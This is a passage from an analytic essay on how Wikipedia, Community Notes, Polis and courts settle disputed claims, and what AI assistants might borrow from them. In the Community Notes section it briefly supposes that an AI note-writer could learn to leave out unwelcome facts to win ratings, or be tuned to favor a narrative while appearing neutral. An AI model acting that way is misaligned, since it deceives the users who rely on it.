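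When editors can't agree, one of them can open a *request for comment*, which invites the whole community to answer a specific question. An editor who took no part then closes the discussion, considering both how many people took each side and how strong their arguments are under Wikipedia's rules. In February 2021, one such request ended without agreement on whether the leak was a conspiracy theory or a minority scientific view. When a request ends without agreement, the existing text normally stays.

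A second request, in May 2021, had more effect. Editors decided that the origin of a disease was not in itself medical information, so the strict medical standard did not cover it, though it still applied to details such as genome sequences. Editors could therefore use good journalism about the investigation, and journalists had more to report now that some scientists and President Biden wanted the laboratory hypothesis investigated.

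The last step is the Arbitration Committee, a small panel that editors elect. It mostly judges how editors behave and leaves the content of articles to others. In June 2021 it authorized administrators to restrict editors who disrupted articles about COVID-19, but it didn't decide where the virus came from.

Editors may reopen a decision if they have new sources or an argument that nobody considered, but repeatedly asking the same question can count as disruption. The idea that COVID-19 leaked from a lab eventually got its own article, but Wikipedia doesn't give it equal treatment with a natural origin. The article states that most scientists favor a natural origin, and Wikipedia still calls the claim of a deliberate bioweapon a conspiracy theory. In October 2023, editors decided against mentioning the FBI's and the Energy Department's conclusions in the article's introduction because this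 would give them undue weight.

That decision is debatable, since intelligence agencies may have evidence that no journal has published. But Wikipedia's editors could describe a disputed claim without endorsing or removing it, which Facebook's ban did not allow.

### How editors turned against fringe views

The most detailed study of how these rules developed is by Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*. He examined the introductions of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, checking each at the end of every year up to 2020. He placed them on a five-step scale:

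1. The article presents the fringe view as normal, without criticism.
2. It presents an active dispute between two sides.
3. It emphasizes the critics' expertise but lets the fringe side reply.
4. It identifies the fringe view as contrary to an overwhelming consensus.
5. It states the mainstream position as fact and explains what is wrong with the fringe view.

The articles generally moved toward the fifth step, and none moved back toward the first. Early versions of the homeopathy article set out what advocates and critics claimed. The 2020 version began by calling homeopathy pseudoscientific.

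Steinsson attributes the change mainly to people leaving. Editors who favored fringe views lost some early disputes, and many then quit or were banned for breaking the rules. The winners stayed, gained experience and outnumbered their remaining opponents. He reports that a change usually needs about two-thirds support. Suppose 60 editors favor a stricter rule and 40 oppose it, so it fails. If 6 supporters and 16 opponents then leave, the rule has 54 votes out of 78, or 69 percent, and passes without anyone changing their mind.

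This probably made Wikipedia more accurate about homeopathy, but the same process would have pushed out the people who left even if they had been right. Steinsson points to the Croatian Wikipedia, which had the same core rules but promoted pseudohistory and anti-gay rhetoric. He also groups conservative editors with supporters of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. His study can't show whether the English Wikipedia lost reasonable conservative views along with unreasonable ones, because he chose only articles linked to fringe claims.

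### Is Wikipedia politically slanted?

In 2012 Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu measured the political slant of 28,000 Wikipedia articles about American politics. The early articles leaned Democratic on average, but the slant shrank over the following decade. Most articles changed only slightly, and the average moved because editors added articles that leaned the other way. So someone who reads a single article might still get a slanted account.

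In 2024 David Rozado, writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that Wikipedia tended to describe right-of-center public figures in somewhat more negative terms than left-of-center ones. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because an accurate article about a politician convicted of fraud will also sound negative.

A study by Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza is more relevant to the source list. Using a collection of nearly 30 million citations, they found that the news outlets Wikipedia cites lean moderately liberal, and that differences in the outlets' factual reliability did not explain this. The reliability ratings came from an outside service that could have its own bias, but the result makes it harder to defend the lean as just a preference for accuracy.

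### Sanger, Wales and Congress

Sanger, who wrote the original neutrality policy, thinks Wikipedia has abandoned it. In September 2025 he proposed nine reforms, including abolishing source blacklists, allowing competing articles on the same subject and letting the public rate articles. He argues that editors who rule out most conservative outlets have decided the result before they compare any views. In Steinsson's example of how this can happen, the New York Times calls something a conspiracy theory and the New York Post disagrees. Editors can state the Times's description as fact because they rate the Post as unreliable.

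Editors reply that they rate outlets on errors and corrections, that a biased outlet can still be reliable, and that anyone can read the discussions. This answer works only if they judge errors by the same standard whatever an outlet's politics. Someone could test that by comparing how often outlets with different politics and different ratings publish false claims.

Sanger's own proposals have drawbacks. He would return to Wikipedia's original neutral point of view policy, under which editors were to use wording that both supporters and opponents could accept. That works well for an article on whether same-sex couples should be allowed to marry, but on vaccines and autism it would prevent editors from stating a well-established answer whenever enough people objected to it. He would also allow competing articles on the same topic, which would leave readers to work out which one is right.

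In June 2026, editors banned Sanger indefinitely. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi Wikipedia vient de tourner le dos à l'un de ses cofondateurs*, he had posted a link on X, where he has 91,000 followers, to an internal discussion about official status for his project to bring more conservative and other underrepresented views to Wikipedia. Editors considered the post an attempt to recruit outside votes. Sanger complained that he had received no formal charges or fair hearing. Editors had reason to object to the recruiting, but they first banned him before the required 72 hours of discussion had passed, and the ban removed another critic of the prevailing interpretation.

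In November 2025 Wales also challenged editors on the talk page of the article "Gaza genocide". He wrote that the article should not state in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide, because the claim was highly contested. He suggested attributing both the accusation and its rejection to governments, legal bodies and other organizations. Many editors answered that he was giving governments' denials the same weight as scholarship. They cited genocide scholars and a United Nations commission of inquiry that had concluded Israel was committing genocide. Israel rejects the charge, and the International Court of Justice had not ruled on it. Wales had no power to overrule the editors. The due-weight rule couldn't settle the dispute because he and the editors disagreed about whose views to weigh.

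In August 2025, Republican Representatives James Comer and Nancy Mace asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, for records on organized attempts to manipulate articles and for identifying information about editors whom the Arbitration Committee had disciplined. In October, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the foundation about left-wing bias, including in the source list. Legislators can reasonably ask about foreign manipulation, but most editors use pseudonyms, and some might stop working on disputed subjects if a government could learn their names.

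### Grokipedia

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers biased. Readers can suggest changes, but a language model decides whether to accept them. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok was more likely to have rewritten a Wikipedia page if its editors had recently been undoing one another's changes. Readers can look up such a dispute in the Wikipedia page's history, but Grokipedia shows only the finished text.

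Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of the 885,279 articles in Musk's Grokipedia at launch and found that 56 percent carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable made up 5.4 percent of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9 percent of Wikipedia's. This comparison assumes that Wikipedia's ratings are right, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a Wikimedia business, but scores from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times.

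Later versions of Grokipedia differ from the one at launch. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; revised October 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles from September 2026. Academic work made up about 27 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 10 percent of Grokipedia's, while the share of posts, personal blogs and similar material was almost five times as high in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic sites among Grokipedia's most-cited sources than among Wikipedia's, but they counted websites, so they could miss a scholarly book that Wikipedia cites through Google Books. The type of source doesn't show whether a particular claim is correct.

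In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek to rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. The models rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39 percent of the time and Wikipedia's 30 percent. Grokipedia's articles favored politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia's were more favorable to those from parties that support gay rights. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly less neutral than Wikipedia.

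Nobody has checked these ratings against human judgments. The models may also rate Wikipedia's style as neutral because they trained on so much of its text. The definition of neutrality in their instructions came from Wikipedia's policy, though removing it in a smaller test changed few ratings. The study is better evidence that Grokipedia has its own slant than that Wikipedia is the right standard.

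### What an AI system could copy

An assistant could adopt several of these rules without editors. It could weigh views by their support in good sources, as OpenAI's similar wording on proportional attention suggests, and rate those sources separately for each subject. It could state well-supported facts directly and attribute disputed claims to whoever makes them. Its developer could also publish its decisions about disputed questions and its reasons, as Wikipedia's editors do.

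An assistant that adopted Wikipedia's policy would need to change the rule that editors may not call even genocide evil in Wikipedia's own voice, although they may quote someone who does. The rule is tolerable in an encyclopedia, where the facts usually make the wrong clear, but a user who asks an assistant whether slavery was wrong deserves an answer.

The arguments between editors are harder for a developer to copy. Wikipedia corrects mistakes partly because people who disagree can see each other's changes, object to them and ask someone uninvolved to decide. A developer's employees can't easily replace these editors, since they work for the same company and may share its outlook. Using several language models instead is also difficult because they often disagree. In the study by Vlahos and colleagues, all four models gave an article the same rating only 24 percent of the time. Claude called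 25 percent of the articles neutral and DeepSeek called 87 percent neutral, so a developer who let either model decide alone would have determined much of the result by choosing that model.

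## Can agreement across political divides show that a claim is uncontested?

Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by arguing with one another, but X (formerly Twitter) uses a calculation. Volunteers in its Community Notes program write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Ranking content by agreement among people who usually disagree, rather than by total votes, is called *bridging*. If it works, it could identify uncontested claims without a panel of experts or a list of trusted sources.

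### How a note gets shown

Twitter started the program in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a note needed 84 percent of its raters to call it helpful, so a group that outnumbered its opponents could win. Twitter switched to bridging in March 2022. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model, which predicts how each rater will rate each note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

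predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how generous this particular rater is.
- i_n is how helpful the note seems after accounting for viewpoints.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The system estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without data on their politics. It adjusts all the terms until its predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible, which gives similar viewpoints to people who rate the same notes alike. In the 2022 design, Birdwatch showed a note if i_n was at least 0.40, rejected it if i_n was −0.08 or below, and otherwise left it pending until more ratings came in.

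Suppose one camp has 80 raters with a viewpoint of +1, and another has 20 raters with a viewpoint of −1. Let μ be 0.30 and i_u be 0 for every rater.

| Note | Helpful, camp of 80 | Helpful, camp of 20 | Helpful, everyone | f_n | i_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 95% | 15% | 79% | 0.40 | 0.25 | Not shown |
| Cross-camp | 70% | 80% | 72% | −0.05 | 0.45 | Shown |

The partisan note's two ratings, 0.95 and 0.15, have a midpoint of 0.55. That is 0.25 above μ, so i_n is 0.25, and the model attributes the rest to viewpoint. The partisan note is more popular overall, but the size of the camps doesn't affect the midpoint, so the larger camp can't raise i_n just by having more members.

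The model also penalizes large values, and it penalizes i_n five times as heavily as f_n, so it attributes a note's popularity to viewpoint whenever possible. If a note had only ten ratings, all favorable and all from the first camp, i_n would be about 0.12 and f_n about 0.58.

X has since changed the rule, and a score of 0.40 is no longer enough by itself. X now runs several versions of the model on different sets of ratings and combines the results. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) report in *Two Fault Lines* that the current system also requires f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5 and sets a minimum for helpful ratings. The Community Notes documentation (2025) describes an accuracy check. If surprisingly many raters mark a note "incorrect" relative to the model's predictions, the note needs a higher score, and X may block it entirely.

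### Are the displayed notes accurate?

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested bridging by showing some users a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41 percent less likely to agree with the post's claim than people who saw the post alone. Notes chosen by the 84 percent rule reduced agreement by 22 percent. Republicans rated the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

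In a second survey in April 2022, the reduction in agreement was only about 26 percent. That figure is more trustworthy than the December one, because the team had used the December survey to choose among algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually due partly to luck.

These surveys measured whether notes were persuasive and seemed helpful, not whether they were true, so a persuasive but false note would also have scored well. In 2024, Matthew Allen and colleagues tested accuracy directly by checking 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines that X had displayed over a year. They judged 97 percent of them entirely accurate.

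This is an impressive result for volunteers writing about such a partisan subject, but it covers only notes that passed. A system can be highly accurate by rejecting many true notes along with the false ones. Wojcik and colleagues deliberately accepted this tradeoff because they thought displaying a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

### Most notes never appear

Andreou and Sirivianos analyzed 213 million ratings of 2.3 million notes, using data from June 2026. X had displayed 10.85 percent of the notes. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* cites a lower figure of 8.3 percent, perhaps because Andreou and Sirivianos left out notes with fewer than five ratings. The share varies a lot by topic:

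| Topic | Average distance of notes from the political center (0 = neutral) | Share displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.31 | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 0.44 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 0.48 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 0.50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 0.40 | 6.3% |

People of all politics dislike fraud, so notes about scams pass easily. Notes about vaccines pass a third as often as notes about scams, but only slightly less often than the average note. We can't tell from the table how many accurate notes X withheld, because volunteers may also write worse notes about politics than about scams. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared 1.9 million notes with data on political views in 13 countries. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, they blame the system's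 design for how little polarizing content gets a note.

Notes also arrive late. The Decoder cites two estimates of the average delay, 26 hours and 65.7 hours. In Twitter's own experiment, users who could see notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the posts with notes. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* describes a 2026 study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, which found that notes reduce sharing once they appear, but often appear after the period when a post spreads fastest. If a note cuts later sharing by 30 percent but appears after three-quarters of the sharing has happened, it prevents only 7.5 percent of the total.

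According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), X responded to criticism of these delays in November 2025 by testing a new way of combining scores. The delay matters less to an assistant than to a social network, because people often ask assistants about claims that have circulated for years.

### Which people usually disagree?

The model uses one number to describe each rater's viewpoint, so it can represent only one kind of disagreement. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that this number mostly tracks whether a rater is on the political left or right. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with two numbers per rater, it predicted ratings left out of the fitting about 6 percent more accurately. Adding a third number barely improved the predictions further. They interpret the second number as trust in institutions, because notes about vaccines and Ukraine have the most extreme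 values on it.

Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X displayed 71.5 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second number, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. A note citing a health agency could therefore satisfy Democrats and Republicans equally and still not be displayed because people who distrust health agencies reject it. Adding the second number wouldn't automatically get such notes displayed, since their i_n is low in both versions of the model. X would have to decide whether to require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the current rule, or across either one, which would be looser.

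In some countries, the model might not find a political divide. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the board's concern that people might rate notes according to their favorite soccer player. The model would then reward agreement between fans of different players, who might share the same politics.

The original design also excluded about half of all raters from the final calculation, through a rule that raters match the provisional result on at least 66 percent of their early ratings and a similar rule for authors. This filter keeps out careless and malicious raters, but also people who persistently disagree with the rest. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2026 paper by Alimohammadi and colleagues, who argue that such systems pressure minority raters to go along with the majority. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization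 in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) credits the switch to bridging with reducing polarization. Some of that reduction could come from raters conforming, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that a claim is uncontested.

Organized groups can also influence the result. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note correcting a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy, which reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that had posted the story then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and within about a day the note lost that status. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that X recalculates a note's status as new ratings arrive, so a displayed note can later disappear. If a developer used displayed notes as a list of settled claims,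 some claims would drop off the list without any new evidence.

### Meta's version and notes written by AI

Meta adopted Community Notes in the United States in 2025 when it ended its fact-checking program there. Meta's *Community Notes* says a note appears only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. Unlike a "false" rating from Meta's fact-checkers, a note doesn't reduce how many people see the post.

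The program began slowly, with about 900 published notes in its first six months. By September 2026, Meta counted more than 50,000 notes and 1.4 million contributors, and said that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objects that these figures are weak evidence of effectiveness. A better measure is how many false posts receive a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes covered 3 percent of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. His review of the 2026 midterm elections, *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that some notes were not fact checks.

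X now also accepts notes drafted by AI, although people still rate them. This could produce notes faster and for more posts. An AI writer could also help by learning to phrase a true correction in a way that annoys neither side. But if its developer trains it to maximize ratings, it may instead learn to leave out whatever one side doesn't want to hear. The Oversight Board, quoted by The Decoder, raises a worse possibility, that someone could tune a model to subtly favor a narrative "while appearing neutral".

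### Polis and a publicly written constitution

Polis, an online tool for public consultation, applies bridging to opinions instead of corrections. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software groups people who voted alike, then looks for statements that every group supports. A statement's score is roughly the product of the groups' agreement rates. With two groups, a statement with 95 percent support in one and 20 percent in the other scores 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.19, while one with 70 and 80 percent scores 0.56.

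In 2015 Taiwan used Polis to consult the public about Uber. Participants split into supporters and opponents of the company, but about 95 percent agreed that the government should push the taxi industry to match Uber's quality of service. The two sides still disagreed about Uber, but officials learned which proposals both would accept.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis in 2023 to ask about 1,000 American adults what principles an AI system should follow. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a *constitution*, a list of principles used in training to judge a model's answers. It then compared a model trained on this constitution with one trained on a constitution its own staff had written. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics and had similar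 political leanings, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

Polis also showed which principles divided people. One group wanted AI to put the common good above individual rights, and the other wanted the reverse, so neither statement entered the constitution. This is a useful way to find contested questions of value. But agreement on a principle doesn't show where to apply it. Both groups approved of the public constitution's preference for answers with "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". A model that applied this literally to vaccines and autism would produce false balance.

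### Agreement is not truth

Mündges (2026) states the main objection to bridging in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*: "Facts do not require a consensus vote to be accurate". He writes on behalf of European fact-checkers, who compete with Community Notes for the platforms' support, but the point is sound. If one side rejects a well-supported fact, bridging classifies it with the smears. In the example with 100 raters, the partisan note would fail with the same score whether it was a smear or a careful summary of the Danish vaccine studies.

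An error that both sides share will pass a test of agreement across political divides. In 1958, a statement that marriages between Black and white people were wrong would have had strong support in both parties. Around 2005, a note advising parents to keep peanuts away from infants at high risk of allergies would probably have passed too. X's check for unexpected "incorrect" ratings can catch a shared error only if some raters recognize it.

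Defenders can reply that bridging was never meant to detect truth. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, who set out the general theory in *Bridging Systems* (2023), want ranking systems to build understanding and trust between opposing groups so that people can disagree productively. On this view, a correction that half its readers dismiss as propaganda achieves little, even if it is right. Raters also respond to evidence, not just politics. Mündges himself reports that notes on X that link to a fact-check are twice as likely to win agreement.

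There is a further argument in favor of bridging, which is that opponents tend to make different mistakes. As a made-up example, suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and it suits one camp. That camp would endorse it 90 percent of the time if it were true and 70 percent if it were false. The other camp, which dislikes the claim, would endorse it 40 percent of the time if it were true and 5 percent if it were false. If the camps judge independently, the probability that the claim is true is:

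| Who endorses the claim | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| The friendly camp, before the other has judged | 56% |
| Both camps | 91% |
| The friendly camp only | 45% |

Endorsement by both political camps is strong evidence for a claim, but rejection by the camp that dislikes it is only weak evidence against it, because that camp would often reject it even if it were true. Both camps can also endorse a false claim if they rely on the same source. In 2005, for example, both would have relied on the same pediatricians, so their judgments about peanuts would not have been independent.

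Bridging can therefore identify factual claims that opponents both accept. An assistant can usually state these directly after checking that the two sides didn't get them from one weak source. But when a claim lacks this agreement, bridging can't show whether it is a fact that one side dislikes or a question on which people reasonably disagree. Claims about legal same-sex marriage and human-caused warming could both fail for the same statistical reason, so the developer would have to examine the arguments about same-sex marriage and the evidence on warming.

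## Can courts, legislatures and governments settle a disputed question?

When one side refuses to concede a question, bridging can't decide it, but a court can issue a ruling that binds both sides. In 2012 a judge in Rimini, Italy, ruled that the MMR vaccine had caused a boy's autism and ordered the health ministry to compensate his family. An appeals court in Bologna overturned the ruling in 2015. The second ruling changed the ministry's legal liability but not the vaccine's effects.

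### What a legal finding does

A legal finding ends a dispute between particular parties under a *standard of proof*, which sets how sure the court must be. In most American civil cases, the party making a claim must show that it is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders in 1995 and a civil jury found him liable for the same deaths in 1997, but both juries may have applied their standard correctly.

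The civil standard of proof divides the risk of error fairly evenly between the parties, but it allows many errors. Suppose 100 unrelated plaintiffs each have a claim that is 60 percent likely to be true. A court that judged the evidence perfectly would rule for all 100, and about 40 of those rulings would be wrong. Once the appeals are over, the losers usually can't reopen their cases, even if a better study appears. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in 1993 that scientific conclusions are always open to revision, but that law "must resolve disputes finally and quickly".

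A trial can still produce good evidence for outsiders. Around 2009, about 5,000 American families were seeking compensation, claiming that vaccines had caused their children's autism. In three test cases about the MMR vaccine, the families relied on a Dublin laboratory that reported measles virus in children's intestines. The molecular biologist Stephen Bustin examined its records and testified that the laboratory had detected DNA. Measles virus contains only RNA, so the DNA came from contamination. The families lost all three cases, even though they only had to show that their claims were more likely than not to be true. An assistant could cite these rulings because of what the trials revealed about the evidence, but not simply because judges issued them.

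### Which facts and experts will a judge accept?

Judges sometimes accept a fact without hearing evidence for it, which lawyers call *judicial notice*. Federal courts may do this only if the fact is "not subject to reasonable dispute", either because people in the area generally know it or because anyone can check it in a source whose accuracy nobody can reasonably question. In 1981 a California judge took judicial notice that the Nazis had gassed Jews at Auschwitz. Mel Mermelstein, a survivor, had sued a group of Holocaust deniers that had offered $50,000 for proof of the gassings and then refused to pay him.

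This rule is close to the epistemic criterion because it depends on whether a dispute is reasonable rather than whether one exists. It is also very strict. Few scientific findings are common knowledge or easy to look up in an unquestionable source, so parties usually have to prove them through expert witnesses.

Until 1993, many American courts admitted scientific testimony only if the relevant experts generally accepted the method behind it. The Supreme Court replaced this rule for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their sons' birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished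 reanalysis of the human data. The Court told judges to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or method, and whether anyone has
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- how often the method gives wrong results, and whether standards control its use
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

Expert consensus is therefore relevant but not decisive, and a careful dissenter may be allowed to testify. When the appeals court reconsidered the case, it still excluded the families' experts, partly because none of them had studied Bendectin before the litigation.

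Judges have not always applied such tests well. In 2009 a National Research Council committee found that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person with high certainty. By then courts had been admitting bite-mark comparisons for decades. A judge who admits testimony has decided only that a jury may hear it, so an assistant shouldn't treat admission as an endorsement.

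### Intelligent design on trial

In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, required ninth-grade biology pupils to hear a statement that Darwin's theory "is not a fact". The statement directed them to a book on *intelligent design*, the view that some features of living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer. Eleven parents sued, arguing that the policy promoted religion in a public school. Judge John Jones heard six weeks of evidence in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* and ruled for the parents in 2005.

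In Kitzmiller v. Dover (2005), the judge had to decide whether a reasonable observer would think the school was endorsing religion, and whether the policy's purpose or main effect was religious. The philosopher Barbara Forrest compared drafts of the intelligent design textbook Of Pandas and People. She found that its editors had replaced about 150 references to creation with references to design after the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that states could not require schools to teach creationism alongside evolution. The biochemist Michael Behe, the school board's main expert, testified that evolution could not explain the immune system. When the parents' lawyer handed him 58 scientific articles and several books on how it had evolved, Behe replied that they were not good enough. He also conceded that astrology would count as a scientific theory under his definition.

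Jones concluded that intelligent design is not science because it relies on supernatural causes, treats any gap in evolutionary theory as evidence for design, and makes objections that scientists have refuted. He did not consult polls showing how many Americans rejected evolution. He expressly took no position on whether intelligent design is true.

The philosopher Larry Laudan had criticized a similar ruling in Arkansas in 1982. He argued that creationists made testable claims about the age of the Earth, and that critics should have called those claims false, not unscientific. This is a good objection, and it applies to an assistant too. Explaining how the immune system evolved teaches a user more than saying that intelligent design "isn't science." But Jones had to decide whether the board was promoting religion, and the book's drafts were strong evidence that it was.

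Later changes in the law also show that such a ruling depends on more than biology. In 2022 the Supreme Court abandoned the tests that Jones had applied. A judge hearing the same case today would have to reason differently, even though the evidence for evolution has grown.

### A historian's errors

The British writer David Irving sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier who distorted evidence. English libel law required Lipstadt and her publisher to prove that what she had written was substantially true. Their main witness, the historian Richard Evans, spent about two years with his assistants tracing Irving's claims to the original documents. Irving had, for example, cited a 1941 note by Heinrich Himmler as proof that Hitler had forbidden the killing of Jews, but the note concerned a single trainload of Jews from Berlin.

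Judge Charles Gray found for Lipstadt in 2000. He asked how an objective, fair-minded historian would treat the evidence, and concluded that no such historian would seriously doubt that there were gas chambers at Auschwitz. Like Jones, he limited his role, writing that it was not his job to make findings about what had happened under the Nazis.

Gray thought Irving's errors were deliberate partly because they so consistently favored Hitler. Checking whether errors favor one side is a useful test for bad faith. If a writer makes ten careless errors, and each is equally likely to help or hurt his case, the chance that all ten help is only 1 in 1,024. The test also has an advantage over judging a dissenter by his funding or motives, because anyone can check the errors. But it could be misleading if a critic looked only for errors that helped one side.

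### When judges leave a medical question open

In the Supreme Court case *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), families challenged a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones for gender transition but permits the same drugs for other conditions. In another Supreme Court case, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a licensed counselor who used only conversation challenged Colorado's ban on *conversion therapy*, which aims to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity.

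| | *Skrmetti* | *Chiles* |
|---|---|---|
| Who appealed to medical consensus | The law's challengers | The state |
| Constitutional issue | Equal protection | Free speech |
| How closely courts must examine the law | Loosely | Very strictly |
| Result | Law upheld, 6–3 | Sent back to the lower courts, 8–1 |

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Skrmetti* that the law classified patients by age and diagnosis, not by sex, so the Court had to uphold it if any reasonably conceivable facts could justify it. He cited an English review, led by the pediatrician Hilary Cass, that called the evidence for these treatments "remarkably weak", and he left the policy to voters and legislators. The Court would probably also have upheld a law allowing the treatments under such a loose test, so the ruling is almost no evidence of whether they work.

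Justice Clarence Thomas went further, arguing that experts have no authority to overrule legislators, that no medical consensus existed on how to treat these children, and that whether a child can consent is an ethical question. He also warned that deference to experts had helped lead the Court to uphold forced sterilization in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). But Virginia's legislature had passed the law that the Court upheld, so the example counts equally against deferring to legislatures.

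Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the law did classify by sex, so Tennessee should have had to justify it with real evidence. The major American medical associations supported access to the treatments, and she thought a court should at least examine the state's reasons for rejecting their view. Thomas was right that there was no international consensus, since English authorities had read the evidence differently. The medical question is therefore open, but that doesn't show that a complete ban was the right response. England's measures were narrower than Tennessee's law, restricting puberty blockers to research and adding a review for giving hormones to patients under 16.

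In *Chiles*, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Colorado discriminated by viewpoint because it let counselors support a client's identity but forbade them to help change it. He noted that the American Psychiatric Association once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. On Colorado's reasoning, a state could then have punished counselors who told a gay client that nothing was wrong. He wrote that a standard of care "cannot mark the outer boundary of what they may say tomorrow". Justice Elena Kagan agreed but wrote that a law restricting such counseling without favoring a side would be a harder case.

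Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented alone. In the text Ms. Magazine published as *14 Powerful Lines From Justice Jackson's Dissent on Conversion Therapy* (2026), she argues that talk therapy is a medical treatment and that patients are entitled to competent care, however it is delivered. In her view, a state may forbid a dietitian to tell an anorexic patient to eat less. The counselor could still criticize the law, write about her views and recommend conversion therapy in public, but could not practice it on children. Jackson also cites the American Psychological Association's finding of no evidence that therapy in childhood could change adult sexual orientation.

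Gorsuch is more persuasive about what a state may forbid, because the profession had been badly wrong about the same subject. But a child in therapy can't evaluate the research and relies on the counselor's license as a sign that somebody has, so Jackson is more persuasive about what a patient may expect. A patient can still sue for malpractice, but only after being injured.

According to SCOTUSblog, the Court strongly hinted that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy would fail the stricter test. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* (2026) reports that 27 states fully or partly ban the practice, so the decision threatens many other laws. The decision is not evidence that conversion therapy works. A view can be false even if people have a right to express it, and an assistant can say so.

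### Pressure on platforms

Government officials can also try to settle a question by persuading private companies to remove one side's arguments. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five individuals, including doctors who had opposed COVID-19 lockdowns, argued that federal officials had pushed social media platforms into suppressing their posts. A district judge agreed in 2023 and restricted officials' contact with the companies. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed the lower courts 6–3 without deciding whether the pressure was unconstitutional.

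Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had often started before the officials contacted them, so the plaintiffs could not show that officials were likely to cause them further harm. Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that at least one plaintiff had shown enough, and that the Court was letting officials get away with subtle coercion. Both had a point, because it is hard to prove why a company deleted a post, and that difficulty makes informal pressure attractive to officials who want to avoid a lawsuit.

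A month earlier, in a case involving the National Rifle Association, the Court had unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to abridge Americans' speech. Yet in October 2025, Apple removed an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. Objecting to one of these episodes only because of who was in power gives developers no principle to follow. A better rule is for developers to publish every official request to change how an assistant answers a question, along with any evidence the officials supplied.

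### History fixed by law

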